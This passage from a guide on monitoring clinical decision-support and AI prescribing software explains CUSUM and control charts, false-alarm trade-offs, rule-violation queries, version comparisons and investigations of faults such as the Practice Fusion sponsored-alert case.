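| 7 | 234 | 58.5% | −0.61 | 3.32 |
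| 8 | 222 | 55.5% | −1.84 | 4.66 |
| 9 | 231 | 57.75% | −0.92 | 5.08 |

The CUSUM signals in month 9. The control chart never signals, because the worst month, at 55%, is above the lower limit of 52.7%.

The CUSUM also gives a rough date and size for the change. C was last zero in month 1, so the decline probably began around then. The average rate from month 2 to month 9 is 57.2%. This estimate tends to exaggerate the change a little, because the chart signals sooner when chance pushes the rate further down.

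### How long detection takes

The run length is the number of points on a chart before it signals. It should be long when nothing has changed, because every signal is then a false alarm, and short after a real change. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives average run lengths for both charts. The second column of the table expresses the chapter's shifts in terms of the acceptance example.

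| Shift in standard errors | Acceptance falls to about | Control chart, months | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5), months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% (no change) | 370.40 | 465.44 |
| 0.5 | 58.8% | 155.22 | 38.00 |
| 1 | 57.5% | 43.89 | 10.38 |
| 2 | 55.1% | 6.30 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 52.7% | 2.00 | 2.57 |

A fall to 57.5% therefore takes an average of about 44 months to detect on the control chart and about 10 on the CUSUM. A separate table from the statistical software maker JMP, in *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, gives 43.96 and 10.4. Both results can be checked by hand. After a shift of one standard error, about 2.28% of months fall outside the control chart's limits, and 1 / 0.0228 is about 44. The fall to 57.5% is 2.5 points, slightly more than one standard error, which lowers the control chart's average to about 42 months. In the CUSUM, a steady fall to 57.5% adds about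 1.02 − 0.5 = 0.52 a month, so the total passes 5 in the tenth month.

These are averages, and individual run lengths vary a lot. With a 2.28% chance of a signal each month, the control chart has a 10% chance of not signalling in the first 100 months.

According to JMP, the control chart is slightly faster for changes larger than about 2.5 standard errors, or six points in this example, so it makes sense to run both methods. The textbook chapter also describes a head start, in which the running total begins at h/2 instead of zero. This cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard error from 10.4 months to 6.35, but shortens the average time to a false alarm only from 465 months to 430. A head start would suit the months just after a software update, when a fault is more likely than usual.

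Plotting weekly instead of monthly rates speeds up detection a little but makes false alarms more frequent. A week has about 92 recommendations and a standard error of 5.1 points, so the same fall is only about half a standard error. According to the table, the control chart takes 155 weeks (about 36 months) to detect the fall, and the CUSUM takes 38 weeks (just under nine months). A control chart that gives a false alarm every 370 points does so about every seven years with weekly rates, compared with every 31 years with monthly rates.

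The published figures are also calculated for a known baseline, but the team has only an estimate. Twelve months of data contain 4,800 recommendations, which give a baseline with a standard error of 0.7 points, or 0.29 of a monthly standard error. An error of that size acts like a small permanent shift. JMP's table gives an average CUSUM run length of 139 months for a shift of 0.25 standard errors, so a baseline that is 0.7 points too high would cut the average time to a false alarm from 465 months to less than 139. With a baseline of only three months, a typical error would be 1.4 points, and a false alarm would come within about three years.

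### Many charts and repeated looks

Hospitals rarely run only one chart, so false alarms add up even if each chart averages only one in 370 months. If a hospital tracks 200 drugs on separate monthly control charts and nothing changes, it can expect 200 / 370.4 = 0.54 false alarms a month, or about one every two months. With CUSUMs it can expect 200 / 465.44 = 0.43 a month.

Widening the limits reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. To allow only one false signal every 20 months across all 200 charts, the hospital would need limits of about 3.66 standard errors instead of three. A single chart would then take about 256 months, or 21 years, to detect the fall from 60% to 57.5%. The hospital could instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of signals that are false. A pharmacist who investigates ten signals a month may be content if two are false. Some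 methods of this kind, such as SAFFRON, work on a continuing stream of tests.

Testing the same measure repeatedly also raises the chance of a false positive. If an analyst compares each new month with the baseline at the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Control charts avoid this by using much stricter limits and measuring performance in run lengths, which already account for repeated testing.

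In a sequential test, the analyst calculates after each case how much better the data fit a specified deterioration than no change, and stops when the total crosses a boundary. The boundaries depend on the error rates the team has agreed to accept, so the team can check the data after every case without raising those rates. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* reports that a risk-adjusted version detected hospitals with unusual results in a statewide clinical registry. This evidence concerns clinical outcomes rather than prescribing software.

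### Adjusting for patients, clinicians and seasons

Standardising by type of alert, as in the earlier case-mix example, becomes unwieldy when there are many patient characteristics to adjust for. Risk adjustment instead uses a model, fitted to the baseline period, to estimate the chance that a clinician would accept each recommendation. The sum of these chances over a month is the expected number of acceptances. Suppose an influx of difficult cases lowers the expected number to 212 out of 400, and clinicians accept 208. The raw rate of 52% would cross the lower limit of the control chart, but a shortfall of four is well within chance variation.

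A CUSUM can also score each recommendation. For a chart designed to detect a change in the odds of acceptance by a factor R, the scores are:

accepted: ln(R / (1 − p + R × p))

not accepted: −ln(1 − p + R × p)

In these formulas, p is the expected chance of acceptance for that recommendation and ln is the natural logarithm. With R = 0.5, a chart is designed to detect a halving of the odds of acceptance. If a clinician rejects a recommendation that had an 80% chance of acceptance, the total rises by 0.51. If the chance was 20%, the total rises by 0.11, because a rejection was already likely.

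Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used CUSUMs based on log-likelihoods to monitor low Apgar scores, which indicate that a newborn is in poor condition. They designed the charts to detect a halving or a 50% rise in the odds, took their baseline from 2001 to 2004 and monitored births in 2005. They kept separate charts for first-time mothers and others, a simpler way to allow for differences in risk.

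Risk adjustment can also hide a fault. If a broken laboratory feed makes patients' kidneys look worse, and the risk adjustment includes kidney function, the expected acceptance rate will change along with the observed one, and the adjusted chart may stay flat. The raw rate and the inputs are therefore worth plotting too.

The formula underestimates the standard error when decisions are clustered by clinician. It counts 400 recommendations as 400 independent decisions, but if 20 clinicians handle 20 each, one sceptical doctor affects 20 results. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of recommendations per clinician and ρ measures how similar one clinician's decisions are to each other. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.05, the variance nearly doubles and the standard error rises from 2.45 to 3.42 points. A team that kept the original limits would get a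 false signal about every 32 months instead of every 370.

This correction is right if different clinicians work each month, or if each clinician's habits vary from month to month. If the same 20 clinicians work steadily, the differences between them are already part of the baseline, and the correction makes the chart less sensitive than it needs to be. The safest check is to compare the spread of the monthly rates in the baseline period with the spread the formula predicts.

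Seasonal changes can also look like drift. Clinics see more chest infections in winter, and new trainees may arrive every summer. In *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht studied daily alert counts at a large teaching hospital. The counts usually dropped between Friday and Saturday because fewer patients came in. They split each series into a weekly pattern, a trend and a remainder, then removed the weekly pattern before testing for a change. They also note that CUSUM needs a fixed reference value and assumes independent data, neither of which suited their counts. Their method estimated the weekly pattern from 140 days of data, which is too short a period to reveal a yearly pattern. To account for a yearly pattern, a team needs several years of data, or at least a comparison with the same month of the previous year.

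### A baseline that already contains the fault

A chart can only show a change from the baseline. If the software was already failing to warn about some dangerous doses when the baseline period began, the baseline includes that failure. The chart will then signal when somebody repairs the software, which will make the repair look like a problem.

A test for change can miss a fault that stays constant throughout the log. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found that faults in alert systems often persist for long periods, and that alerts that fail to appear are particularly hard to notice. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem at the Mayo Clinic, where some alerts appeared too often. Eight of the alerts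 that produced the most overrides had flat trends over six months, yet staff overrode them 95% of the time on average, compared with 75% for most other alerts.

Before freezing a baseline, a team should therefore have someone review a sample of its cases. Comparison with other organisations can help too. Walker, Bacon and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data*, applied CUSUM to measures on OpenPrescribing, a website that compares prescribing by general practices and local health bodies in England. They tracked each one's rank among its peers, so a national change in prescribing would not trigger an alert on every chart. But if every practice uses the same faulty software, they will all drift together, so their ranks will stay the same.

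### Drift hidden in a subgroup

Suppose 40 of the 400 monthly recommendations concern patients with kidney disease. After an update, the dose advice for them gets worse, and acceptance falls from 60% to 35%. Clinicians still accept 60% of the other 360. The overall acceptance rate is (0.60 × 360 + 0.35 × 40) / 400 = 57.5%, so the control chart for all patients would take about 44 months to signal.

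A separate chart for the 40 kidney patients has a larger standard error, 7.7 points, but the fall within this group is 25 points, or more than three standard errors. That chart would signal in about two months. But nobody knew beforehand that kidney patients would be affected, and charting every combination of age, diagnosis, drug and clinic would soon produce hundreds of charts and frequent false alarms. A reasonable compromise is to choose perhaps ten subgroups in advance, based on where a mistake would do the most harm, and treat anything found by a wider search as a lead to test on new data.

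### Monitoring as two-sample testing

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that monitoring of clinical AI is mostly sporadic and manual. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose treating monitoring as a set of two-sample hypothesis tests, each comparing a batch of data from before deployment with a later batch. A hospital could also compare two periods after deployment.

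One set of tests looks for changes in the data. The null hypothesis is that the two batches come from the same distribution:

H₀: P₀ = P₁

The tests compare P₀, the distribution in the earlier period, with P₁, the distribution in the later one. For a single variable such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For many variables at once, Dolin and colleagues suggest methods such as maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the two periods' batches as a whole. A test of the inputs alone doesn't require anyone to judge whether the software was right, so a hospital can run it on every case with little effort. But a significant result means only that the patients or their data have changed, and the software may still handle the new patients well.

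Another test asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ (tau):

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ and M₁ are measures of performance, such as accuracy, in the two periods, and τ is the largest drop the hospital considers clinically acceptable. Suppose reviewers agreed with 90% of 400 recommendations last year and 82% of 400 this year, and the tolerance is five points. The standard error of the difference is 2.4 points. An ordinary test for any fall gives 8 / 2.4, or about 3.3 standard errors, which is highly significant. The test against the tolerance gives (8 − 5) / 2.4, or about 1.2, which is below the 1.64 required for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The hospital can conclude that performance has fallen, but not that it has fallen by more than five points.

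As Dolin and colleagues have written it, this test assumes there has been no unacceptable drop in performance until the data show one. A hospital that reviews only 20 cases will therefore almost never reject H₀, however bad the software has become. Dolin and colleagues say this kind of test is useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but for that the hospital would need to swap the hypotheses and assume an unacceptable drop until the data rule it out. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 3 to 13 points, so the hospital could not rule out an unacceptable drop either.

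The main practical obstacle is the number of cases experts must judge. If the true drop is eight points and the tolerance is five, the hospital would need about 1,630 reviewed cases in each period for an 80% chance of a significant result. Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing the most informative cases for review, or using substitutes for expert judgement such as laboratory results, but they note that substitutes add errors and can drift too. Patient outcomes are an awkward substitute because treatment can change them, as in the earlier sepsis example.

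They also propose a test for errors that move from one group to another. It checks whether there has been a change in the joint distribution of patients' characteristics and a variable Z, which is 1 when the prediction was correct and 0 when it was wrong. For example, suppose half the patients are over 70 and accuracy is 90% in both age groups. If accuracy rises to 96% among younger patients and falls to 84% among older ones, overall accuracy stays at 90%, but the test will detect the change in the joint distribution if the sample is large enough.

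In the proposed workflow, a team first tests for a change in the data and then tests performance if it finds one. If the first step uses only the easier test of inputs, the team would miss a change in the standard of care, such as the lower blood-pressure target in the earlier example, and would not go on to check performance. To avoid this, the team could also do a small review of performance at regular intervals, whatever the inputs show.

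The proposal is a position paper that reports no hospital trial, and it covers only predictive models, not language models. It also assumes that cases within each period are independent. Dolin and colleagues criticise a rival method, conformal prediction, because patients at the same site resemble each other, which violates its assumptions. Their own tests have the same weakness unless the analyst corrects for clustering.

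### Anomaly detectors tested on alert logs

None of the main published studies of these methods uses a log of machine-learning prescribing advice. The closest evidence comes from rule-based alerts, where researchers tested whether statistical methods could find faults from alert counts alone.

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of data on 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon. One expert looked at a graph of each alert and picked out 21 with suspicious changes. The team investigated and found that four were malfunctions and eight had innocent explanations, but could not classify the other nine. An alert about the blood thinner enoxaparin, for instance, had appeared 60 to 100 times a month for several years and then fell below ten. Neither the hospital's analysts nor its users had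 identified any of the four malfunctions before the study.

The team then tried control charts for counts on the same data. Only 154 alerts had been stable enough for long enough to chart. Among these, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 (95%) that the expert had found suspicious. They also flagged 44 that he had considered normal, which is about a third of the normal alerts, based on the published counts. Of the 62 flagged alerts, he had found only 18 (29%) suspicious.

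The 95% measures agreement with one expert's visual judgment, not success in finding confirmed faults, so it is less impressive than it looks. The only alert missed appeared fewer than ten times a day. The team's rules probably contributed to the high number of false alarms. An alert counted as anomalous if it broke any of four rules, such as eight consecutive points on one side of the average, and each extra rule adds false signals. One confirmed malfunction was an influenza vaccination alert that staff had forgotten to switch on for two winters. The expert spotted it because the usual winter peak was missing, which an ordinary control chart is poorly suited to catch.

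*Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) compared six models on four alerts with known malfunctions in Boston. Five of the models detected anomalies in the alerts for lead testing in children and for pneumococcal vaccination. The sixth, E-Divisive with Median, detected anomalies in an alert about thyroid tests for patients on the heart drug amiodarone. The choice of model evidently matters, but four alerts are too few to estimate how often each model would detect a malfunction.

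In *Change-Point Detection for Monitoring Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Liu, Wright and colleagues tested a method on daily counts from 14 alert rules with 22 known changes. The method runs three models side by side, one for normal behaviour, one for a single odd day and one for a lasting shift. When an unusual count arrives, the method waits one more day before estimating the probability of a lasting shift. The average detection delay was 3.32 days with the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of normal days, and 1.18 days with it set to give them on 5%. A missed change counted as a delay of 14 days.

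Those error rates would be hard to manage across a whole hospital. With 200 rules, a daily false-positive rate of 1% means two false alarms a day, and 5% means ten. Liu, Wright and colleagues also simulated changes of different sizes. Their method performed much better than the alternatives when the number of alerts doubled or halved, but when the number rose by a fifth or fell by a sixth, every method did little better than random guessing. The fall from 60% to 57.5% in the running example is smaller still, a relative change of only 4%. A longer observation period would help detect small changes, since these methods used only about two weeks of past data.

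At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues used graphs and expert discussion instead of an automatic test. They screened about 1,500 interruptive alerts from the first half of 2023, excluding drug interaction and drug allergy warnings. Eleven alerts produced nearly half of all overrides, and three of those had risen sharply. The team did not calculate hit or false-alarm rates. Their approach puts the most disruptive alerts first, but an alert that has stopped appearing produces no overrides and so would not rank near the top.

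### Statistical significance and clinical importance

Critics of purely statistical monitoring object that significance depends on the number of cases as well as on the size of the change. In a national renewal service with a million recommendations a month, the monthly acceptance rate would have a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. A fall in acceptance from 60% to 59.8% would be four standard errors, and a control chart would usually signal within a month or two, although hardly anybody would consider the change important.

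*A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* reports that the share of erroneous free-text responses fell from 0.6% to 0.5% after a hospital redesigned an alert. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0431), but the authors doubted that it mattered in practice because both percentages were low.

The opposite case, in which a test misses a harmful change, is more dangerous. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 contains a serious dosing error, and an update doubles the rate to two in 1,000. At 400 recommendations a month, the expected number of errors rises from 4.8 to 9.6 a year. The hospital would have to count at least ten errors in the year for a one-sided test to be significant at the 5% level. The chance of that is about 49%, so the hospital would be slightly more likely than not to miss the doubling. This optimistically assumes that somebody finds every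 error.

A tolerance like Dolin and colleagues' τ lets a test ignore trivial changes, if clinicians set it before seeing the results. It does not help with rare harms, which produce too few events to test. Guan and colleagues distinguish gradual degradation from "hard failures", in which a single abnormal input, such as an extreme laboratory value, causes a confident but wrong prediction. Tests that compare whole distributions are not designed to catch one such case. For errors that could kill a patient, such as a tenfold overdose of methotrexate, a hospital should investigate the first occurrence without waiting for a chart to signal.

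## How investigators find violations and trace a change to its cause

A chart can show that a rate has changed and roughly when, but investigators still have to find out why. Some failures never show up on a chart because they are too rare or were already present when the baseline began, so investigators also search the log directly for decisions that broke a written rule.

### Turning a written rule into a query

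Suppose a clinic's software recommends whether to renew metformin, and the clinic has this rule: do not renew metformin if the latest eGFR is below 30 or the test is more than a year old. The eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate) is a measure of kidney function from a blood sample, and lower numbers mean weaker kidneys. To check the rule across thousands of requests, an analyst writes it as a query, a set of conditions that a database applies to every record:

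```
for each metformin request where the software advised renewal
or the clinician renewed:
    test = latest eGFR reported before the decision
    if there is no test                     -> flag "no test"
    if the eGFR is below 30                 -> flag "low"
    if the sample is more than 365 days old -> flag "old"
```

The analyst has to settle several points that the written rule leaves open. The analyst has to translate "metformin" into a list of drug codes, including those for tablets that combine metformin with another diabetes drug, and define "latest" as the latest result reported before the decision. If the laboratory takes blood on Monday and reports an eGFR of 27 on Wednesday, a renewal on Tuesday did not break the rule, but a query that uses the newest result now in the database would flag it.

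The "no test" line is there because, in most databases, comparing a missing value with 30 gives neither true nor false. A query that looked only for low values and old samples would silently skip every patient who had never had the test.

Before anyone relies on the query, the analyst should run it on cases that a pharmacist has already checked by hand, including some that obey the rule. The analyst can check whether the code list is incomplete by searching drug names for "metformin" and comparing the number of results with the number the code list finds. The analyst should also look for patients with a recent eGFR of 30 or more whose renewals the software refused. Those refusals don't break the rule, but they could leave patients without their tablets.

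### Sorting the flagged cases

A flagged case is not necessarily a violation. In a hypothetical example, the software handles 2,000 metformin requests in April and the query flags 70 of them. For each flagged case, the analyst compares the data the software received, what it recommended and what the clinician did.

| What the records show | Cases | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The software had the low or outdated result and still recommended renewal | 16 | Violation by the software |
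| The software advised against renewal, and the clinician renewed without a permitted reason | 11 | Violation by the clinician |
| The software advised against renewal, and the clinician renewed for a permitted reason | 15 | Justified exception |
| The laboratory had a new, low result, but the software received only an older, acceptable one | 8 | Fault in the data feed |
| Nobody has a record of an eGFR | 20 | Missing test |

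The query flagged 3.5% of requests, but only 27 of them, or 1.35%, were violations by the software or the clinician. A flagged request may have a permitted reason. For example, the patient may have a blood test booked for Friday, and the protocol allows a two-week supply until then. If the clinician didn't record the reason, the case will look like a violation until somebody asks.

In the eight cases with a faulty feed, the software applied the rule correctly to the wrong data. The analyst can find these cases only by comparing the inputs in the log with the laboratory's own database. In another 20 cases, the patient has never had a test, and the protocol covers only tests that are too old. The clinic could reasonably treat a missing test like an old one. These patients need a blood test, and the analyst should count their cases separately until the clinic decides.

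If clinicians approved 13 of the 16 renewals in the first group, both the software and the clinician broke the rule in those 13 cases. The other three are near misses, which a search of completed renewals alone would not have found.

### An order of inquiry

Suppose that in May the software recommends renewal against the kidney rule in 2.4% of requests, up from 0.8% in April, and the control chart signals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, tells oversight staff to consider drift in the model, mismatched data, misuse that the interface encourages, limits in the training data, and organisational factors such as workload. It's easy to pick the likeliest of these and look for evidence that fits. A fixed order of inquiry guards against that, and it makes sense to start with the quick checks that could make the later ones unnecessary:

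1. Check that the log is complete.
2. Check the data feeds and drug codes.
3. Compare the rate under each software version.
4. Re-run stored cases on the old and new versions.
5. Break the change down by case mix.
6. Read the charts of individual patients.

An incomplete log can produce a false signal of drift. If a server fault in May loses two thirds of the records, all from clinics whose patients rarely have kidney disease, the log might hold 667 requests instead of 2,000. The same 16 bad recommendations would make up 2.4% of requests instead of 0.8%. Comparing the log with the pharmacy's count of metformin prescriptions, by clinic and day, would reveal the gap within an hour or so.

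Chance can also push a chart past its threshold, particularly when each point is based on few patients. At the intensive care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM to track the gap between the sexes in how well an organ-failure model ranked patients by risk. In early February 2026, the cumulative sum for circulatory failure reached 0.231, just above the warning threshold of 0.225, and then fell. They concluded that the spike probably came from small patient groups in individual 18-day periods. The baseline came from only two such periods, which is very little data for setting a threshold.

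### Faults in data feeds and drug codes

The best-documented investigations of this kind concern rule-based alerts. In 2016, Wright and colleagues described four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. An alert reminding doctors to test thyroid function in patients on the heart drug amiodarone stopped working after staff changed the drug's internal identifier in another system. An alert for lead screening in children stopped after somebody edited its rule by mistake. A software upgrade set off many spurious alerts. In the fourth case, a fault in an external drug classification system led an alert to suggest aspirin and similar drugs for patients who were already taking one.

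In three of the four cases, nobody had changed the alert's logic. The person who changed amiodarone's identifier had no reason to think of the thyroid alert. Such a fault may also take effect slowly. If only new prescriptions carry the new identifier, alerts decline over months as existing patients stop the drug, and a reviewer could mistake the decline for better prescribing.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, and 27 of the 29 who responded had seen a malfunction in their own systems. Most of their health systems had had at least one in the previous 12 months, according to a US patient safety agency's summary of the survey. However, few officers responded, and those who had seen malfunctions may have been more willing to reply.

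Wright, Ai and colleagues later used interviews and alert counts from several organisations to develop a taxonomy, published in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018). They found the same patterns across different record systems. Typical causes were updates to codes, software upgrades, errors in moving alerts from one computing environment to another, and mistakes in the original alert design.

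*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases of alert errors involving the route, which is how a drug enters the body, such as by mouth or as an eye drop. Some cases involved false alarms, and others involved alerts that failed to appear. A common cause was that the alert's list of routes included some through which the drug never reaches the bloodstream in significant amounts. For example, an alert about the risks of steroid tablets could appear for a patient using a steroid cream.

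These studies predate current AI tools, but machine-learning systems depend on the same feeds and codes. At Clalit Health Services, the Israeli provider mentioned earlier, measured blood levels of the enzyme LDH shifted after laboratories changed test kits in March 2023. LDH was one of 48 inputs to the model, which helped nurses decide which chronic patients to follow up first.

To estimate how much the LDH shift mattered, Noori and colleagues ran the model on patient data at three-month intervals up to September 2024, once with the shifted values and once with corrected ones. They report that after 18 months, the shift would have moved the risk score by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and by more than one point for about 1%. These changes were small because LDH had little weight in the model. A similar shift in eGFR would matter much more to the metformin software,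 since any patient with an eGFR near 30 could end up on the wrong side of the limit.

### When the data are old

A feed can deliver correct values that are no longer current. The Bern model, called BEACON, estimates every five minutes whether a patient's circulation is likely to fail. One of its inputs is lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Noori and colleagues took the predictions made in the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed and grouped them by the time since the last lactate test. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

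The model probably learned to treat a long gap between tests as a good sign because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. A clinician who saw the risk score fall might have thought the patient was recovering, when nobody had tested the patient's blood for a day. The developers had considered this problem before deployment and found only a minor effect, but their analysis had excluded time points with missing lactate or blood pressure measurements, where the problem was worst.

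A control chart would probably have missed this fault, because it was there from the first day. The investigators found it by plotting the model's output against the age of an input. Any team can do this if its log records when each test was done. The one-year limit in the metformin rule protects against the same danger. Without such a limit, a machine-learning recommender could treat the absence of recent kidney tests as evidence of healthy kidneys.

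Another finding at Bern began with staff complaints that BEACON sounded too many alarms just after patients arrived. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms did come within the first hour after admission. The alarm rate in that hour was about 0.16 per patient for those who later developed organ failure and 0.17 for those who remained stable, so early alarms barely distinguished the two groups. Doctors are usually at the bedside during that hour anyway. The hospital stopped sending them alerts from the first hour. A hospital that does this should keep logging the suppressed alerts so that it can check later whether any would have helped.

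### Comparing versions

If the feeds and codes are sound, investigators next check whether a software change is responsible. The simplest way is to split the log by version and compare violation rates. If the old version broke the kidney rule in 0.8% of requests up to 6 May and the new one broke it in 2.7% from 7 May, the update is a likely cause.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the update caused the change, because several things often change at once. Al Wahsh and colleagues list new clinical recommendations, workflows, technology releases and institutional policies among the causes of alert malfunctions, and a hospital may introduce some of these on the same day. A shared calendar of such changes makes the investigation much quicker. If some clinics received the update two weeks before others, the analyst can compare the two groups over those two weeks, which rules out most other explanations.

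A tool's version has to cover everything that can alter its recommendations. For a rule-based tool, this includes the drug tables and thresholds. For a language model, it also includes the hospital's instructions to the model, its settings and any guideline documents it retrieves. A hospital that logs only the model's name would miss an edit to the instructions that changed every recommendation.

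### Re-running stored cases

A more direct test is to give both versions the same cases. The analyst takes the stored inputs from April's 2,000 requests, runs them through the old and new versions, and counts how often each recommends renewal against the rule. Running May's requests through both versions as well separates the effect of the software from the effect of the patients. The results might look like this:

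| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| April's requests | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| May's requests | 0.9% | 2.4% |

The rate rose by 1.6 points. Switching from April's patients to May's while keeping the old version raises it by only 0.1 points. Switching to the new version while keeping April's patients raises it by 1.4. The remaining 0.1 arises because the update raises the rate slightly more for May's patients than for April's. The update therefore caused most of the increase.

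Because both versions are given the same patients' data, the analyst can also compare them case by case. Suppose that among April's 2,000 requests, both versions break the rule in 12, only the old version breaks it in 4, and only the new version breaks it in 32. If the versions were equally likely to break the rule, the 36 cases on which they differ would split roughly evenly, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 32 to 4 would be about two in a million. This calculation is McNemar's test, which can detect a difference with far fewer cases than a comparison of two separate groups of patients.

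With a language model, some of the differences will be random, and running the old version twice on the same cases shows how many to expect. But random differences should also split about evenly, so they cannot explain a split of 32 to 4.

The method works only if the old version of the software is still available and the hospital can retrieve the inputs exactly as the software received them. A re-run shows what the software would recommend, but not what clinicians would have done with the new advice.

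### Unannounced updates to a vendor's model

Many hospitals use a language model that runs on a vendor's computers. The vendor can change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without any action by the hospital. If the product name stays the same, the log may show one version for the whole year even though the recommendations changed partway through.

Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, point out that failures of AI systems can be hard to reproduce because they may depend on the prompt, hidden system instructions or model settings. They advise preserving the input, output, version and context of use as soon as somebody reports a problem. This is urgent for a hosted model because once the vendor withdraws the old version, nobody can re-run it, and the stored outputs are the only evidence of how it behaved.

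A hospital can log each answer with the most exact version identifier the vendor provides and the hospital's own instructions and settings. The MedLog format from the first section can store these details, including the databases a model searched and any edits made to the model while in use. The hospital can also run a fixed set of stored cases every night. If the answers change from one night to the next while the hospital's own settings stay the same, the vendor has probably changed something.

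The set has to be large enough to include cases that an update affects. If an update alters the recommendation in 3% of cases, a set of 20 has a 54% chance of containing none of them (0.97²⁰), while a set of 200 has about a 0.2% chance. This assumes that an unchanged model always gives the same answer to the same case. If two runs of the same version already differ in 5% of cases, the team has to run each case several times and look for a rise above that rate. The set should also include cases near the thresholds of important rules, such as patients with an eGFR of 29 or 31, because an update is most likely to change the advice there.

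The log may contain other clues. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists unusual processing times and the number of IT support requests among the signals oversight staff should watch. If the average response time halves overnight, a different model may well be running. Model changes are a concern in other parts of medicine too. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) recommends version control and periodic revalidation, particularly for large general-purpose models that developers update or that use outside knowledge sources.

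### Breaking the change down and reading charts

Once a team knows that an update caused most of the increase, it needs to find out which patients are affected. Suppose 27 of the 32 requests that only the new version got wrong were for combination tablets. The developers probably left those products out of the new drug table, so the software never applied the kidney rule to them. The team can find this pattern in minutes by grouping the errors by product, whereas a reviewer reading charts at random might not see a single such case.

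A model can have a serious problem in a very small group. In New York, Noori and colleagues examined a model that predicts missed appointments, not prescriptions. It overpredicted missed appointments in the morning, afternoon and night, but underpredicted them in the evening, when it expected 31.7% of patients to miss their appointments and 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so this error hardly affected the overall figures. The mix of patients also differed, with women's health accounting for 42.2% of evening appointments but only 5.9% of the others.

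Investigators read charts last because it is slow work, but the chart may be the only record of why a clinician agreed to a renewal or whether the patient was harmed. Mui and colleagues propose modeling these reviews on morbidity and mortality conferences, where surgeons discuss deaths and complications without assigning blame. Reviewers identify what triggered the failure, how it arose, how it affected care and what should change.

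One of Mui and colleagues' illustrative cases involves methotrexate, which patients with arthritis take once a week. A patient's medication history arrives incomplete, and the label on a bottle from elsewhere says to take the drug daily. The software follows the label and recommends a refill that could be fatal. The software made an error, but the missing history also contributed. Mui and colleagues recommend a fixed check on how often the patient takes methotrexate, a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills, and monitoring of similar cases. The monitoring could be a query like the one for metformin.

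Evidence for the format is limited so far. Two clinicians applied it to five such cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors, and real cases are messier than prepared ones. The format is still useful when records are missing, because reviewers classify what they can and treat the missing log or unknown version as a weakness that the hospital should fix.

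### An alert that a drug company paid for

Investigators who follow this order of inquiry assume that the software was designed to help patients and that something then went wrong. At Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that sold electronic health records, the design itself was corrupt. In January 2020, the company agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion admitted that it had solicited and received kickbacks from a major opioid company. The opioid company's marketing department paid nearly $1 million for a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and helped design it. The law firm Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) notes that the settlement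 identifies the opioid company only as "Pharma Co. X".

The civil settlement also covered allegations about 13 other arrangements with drug companies, for which there has been no finding of liability. The Department of Justice alleged that sponsors helped choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it appeared and sometimes wrote its text.

The system that produced the pain alert generated more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019, according to court documents cited in MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme*. The Department of Justice says doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts, but it does not estimate how many they would have written without the alerts.

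Most of the six checks would have found nothing wrong. The log could have been complete and the drug codes correct, and stored cases would have given the same result every time, because the alert was working as its sponsor intended. A clinic with records from before the alert might have noticed a rise in opioid prescriptions, but a clinic that joined later would have had the alert's influence in its baseline.

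To catch a case like this, an investigator has to compare the alert's criteria with independent guidelines and find out who wrote the criteria and who paid for them. Version records should therefore include each rule's author, clinical source and any sponsor. Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors went further by requiring an independent oversight organisation to approve any sponsored alert before launch and the company to publish documents about its conduct on a website.

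### Deciding in advance who acts

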